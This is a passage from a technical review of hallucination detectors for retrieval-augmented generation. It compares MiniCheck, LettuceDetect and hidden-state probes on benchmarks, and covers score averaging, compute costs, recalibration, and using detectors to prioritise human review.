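Nearly all of the probe's advantage is on summaries. A restaurant's record lists facts that a text classifier can match directly, whereas a summary rewords its source.

MiniCheck did much worse than either, with an F1 of 0.577 at a threshold of 0.5, compared with 0.52 for flagging everything. Rathmayr and colleagues gave it whole responses, and it hadn't been trained on RAGTruth. On LLM-AggreFact, which Singh's detectors hadn't been trained on, MiniCheck beat all seven of them. The ranking of these detectors therefore depends heavily on which ones were trained on data similar to the test data. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers evaluate such detectors, recommends that every result be reported with the source of the training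 labels, the calibration method and the rule for combining sentence scores.

*Beyond Document Grounding* (2026) shows that ready-made detectors can fail badly on new material. On answers from coding agents, a 7B version of MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.67, the same as if it had flagged everything. HHEM, Lynx and Granite Guardian, also ready-made, had F1 scores of 0.61 to 0.66. A new 2B version of LettuceDetect, trained for this kind of material, had an F1 of 0.835.

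Another alternative needs no labels for training a classifier. In *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, Cheung (2025) split each answer into sentences, asked two small models whether the source supported each sentence, and combined their probabilities of "yes". The test used about 100 questions on an employee handbook, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. The best F1 for telling correct answers from partly correct ones was 0.81, higher than from prompting ChatGPT or asking one small model about the whole answer. But Cheung chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on a small dataset, so the score is probably somewhat too high.

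### Combining a probe with a text detector

Rathmayr and colleagues got their best results by averaging the probe's score with LettuceDetect's. They took LettuceDetect's highest score anywhere in the response and computed

combined score = 0.45 × LettuceDetect + 0.55 × probe

| Detector | AUROC | F1 at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.864 | 0.792 | 0.101 |
| 14B probe | 0.894 | 0.763 | 0.073 |
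| Average of the two | 0.924 | 0.820 | 0.037 |

Averaging helps because the two detectors make different mistakes. It also works with a small observer, since the 3B model reached an AUROC of 0.915 and an F1 of 0.809 in the same combination.

The gain in ranking is solid, but the gain in F1 is less certain because Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weight of 0.45 on the test set. With equal weights, AUROC stays at 0.924 but F1 falls to 0.804, only 0.012 above LettuceDetect alone. Low base rates also remain a problem. On GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's responses, the average had an F1 of 0.56 to 0.58, better than the probe's 0.40 but far below the pooled figure. Text detectors can also reach a similar F1 on RAGTruth without a probe. The 2B version of LettuceDetect scores 0.818, and RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model, scores 0.839.

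Running the probe only when the text detector's score is inconclusive would take less compute. Rathmayr and colleagues tested this by keeping the text detector's score when it was below 0.09 or above 0.79, and using the probe's score otherwise. This kept the text detector's score for about 54% of the responses in a larger benchmark run. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, AUROC rose by 0.019 to 0.029, but the best achievable F1 fell by 0.026 to 0.042.

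They attribute this to the final scores mixing two scales. The first stage gives most settled responses a score near 0, while the probe spreads the uncertain ones across the middle, so no single threshold suits both groups. I don't think this fully explains it, because any threshold between 0.09 and 0.79 leaves the settled verdicts unchanged and could be tuned for the probe alone. Routing also loses information that averaging keeps, because it drops the text detector's score on uncertain responses and never uses the probe to correct the first stage's confident mistakes. The two designs also had different inputs, since the first stage used word overlap and simple embeddings in addition to LettuceDetect.

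### Running costs

The observer's pass through the text takes nearly all of the time. These are averages for a RAGTruth response on an A100.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base or large | 53 or 81 ms |
| Qwen2.5 3B observer | 60 ms |
| Qwen2.5 7B or Llama 3.1 8B observer | about 120 ms |
| Qwen2.5 14B observer | 198 ms |
| Applying the probe | under 0.5 ms |

At 60 ms per response, the 3B observer could check about 60,000 responses an hour on one A100, compared with about 18,000 for the 14B observer. Running the 3B observer and then LettuceDetect-large takes about 141 ms. Running them at the same time on two A100s should take 81 ms, but Rathmayr and colleagues measured an overhead of about a third, which would make it roughly 108 ms. Methods that sample several new answers and compare them take seconds.

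These times are for probes on hidden states. Tan and colleagues' scores take 42 seconds per example on a smaller graphics card, which is too slow when a user is waiting.

### When to refit and when to recalibrate

A team has to refit the probe whenever it changes the observer, the layer, the input template or the numerical precision. Fitting a probe took Rathmayr and colleagues 14 to 50 minutes per observer, including the pass over the training responses. The team can reuse the labels, so refitting takes little work. It should then set the threshold again, since the new probe's scores may have a different distribution.

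A new generator may not require a refit, but it can change the base rate enough to make the old threshold useless. In RAGTruth's test set, switching from Mistral 7B to GPT-4 would lower the rate from 56% to 9%. The share of responses that the detector flags gives an early warning:

estimated base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

If the detector in the first example flags 21.5% of responses, the estimated share of responses with unsupported claims is (0.215 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 10%. This estimate depends on accurate values for the recall and false-alarm rate, which may also change with the generator. The only reliable check is to label a small new random sample of responses, including some that the detector passed.

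### Ranking for review or blocking automatically

The evidence best supports using a detector to decide which responses people should check first. Suppose 200 of 2,000 responses are unsupported, and reviewers can read only 200. Reading 200 at random would find about 20 of the unsupported responses. Reading the 200 highest-scoring responses would find about 116, if the detector ranks as well as the one in the first example and its scores follow the same bell curves. This use needs no threshold, and poor calibration doesn't matter as long as the order is right. A detector can also send its highest-scoring responses to a slower and more accurate checker.

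The evidence doesn't support blocking responses without review. At a 10% base rate, the detector in the first example would withhold 270 supported answers to stop 160 unsupported ones, and would still let 40 unsupported ones reach users. A system also shouldn't label the remaining answers "verified", because 2.5% of the 1,570 answers that pass are unsupported. That is much lower than 10%, but may still be too many for medical or financial advice.

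Even ranking responses for review requires some local labels first, because Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors performed close to chance on new data. If the ranking is random, reading the top responses finds no more errors than picking responses at random.
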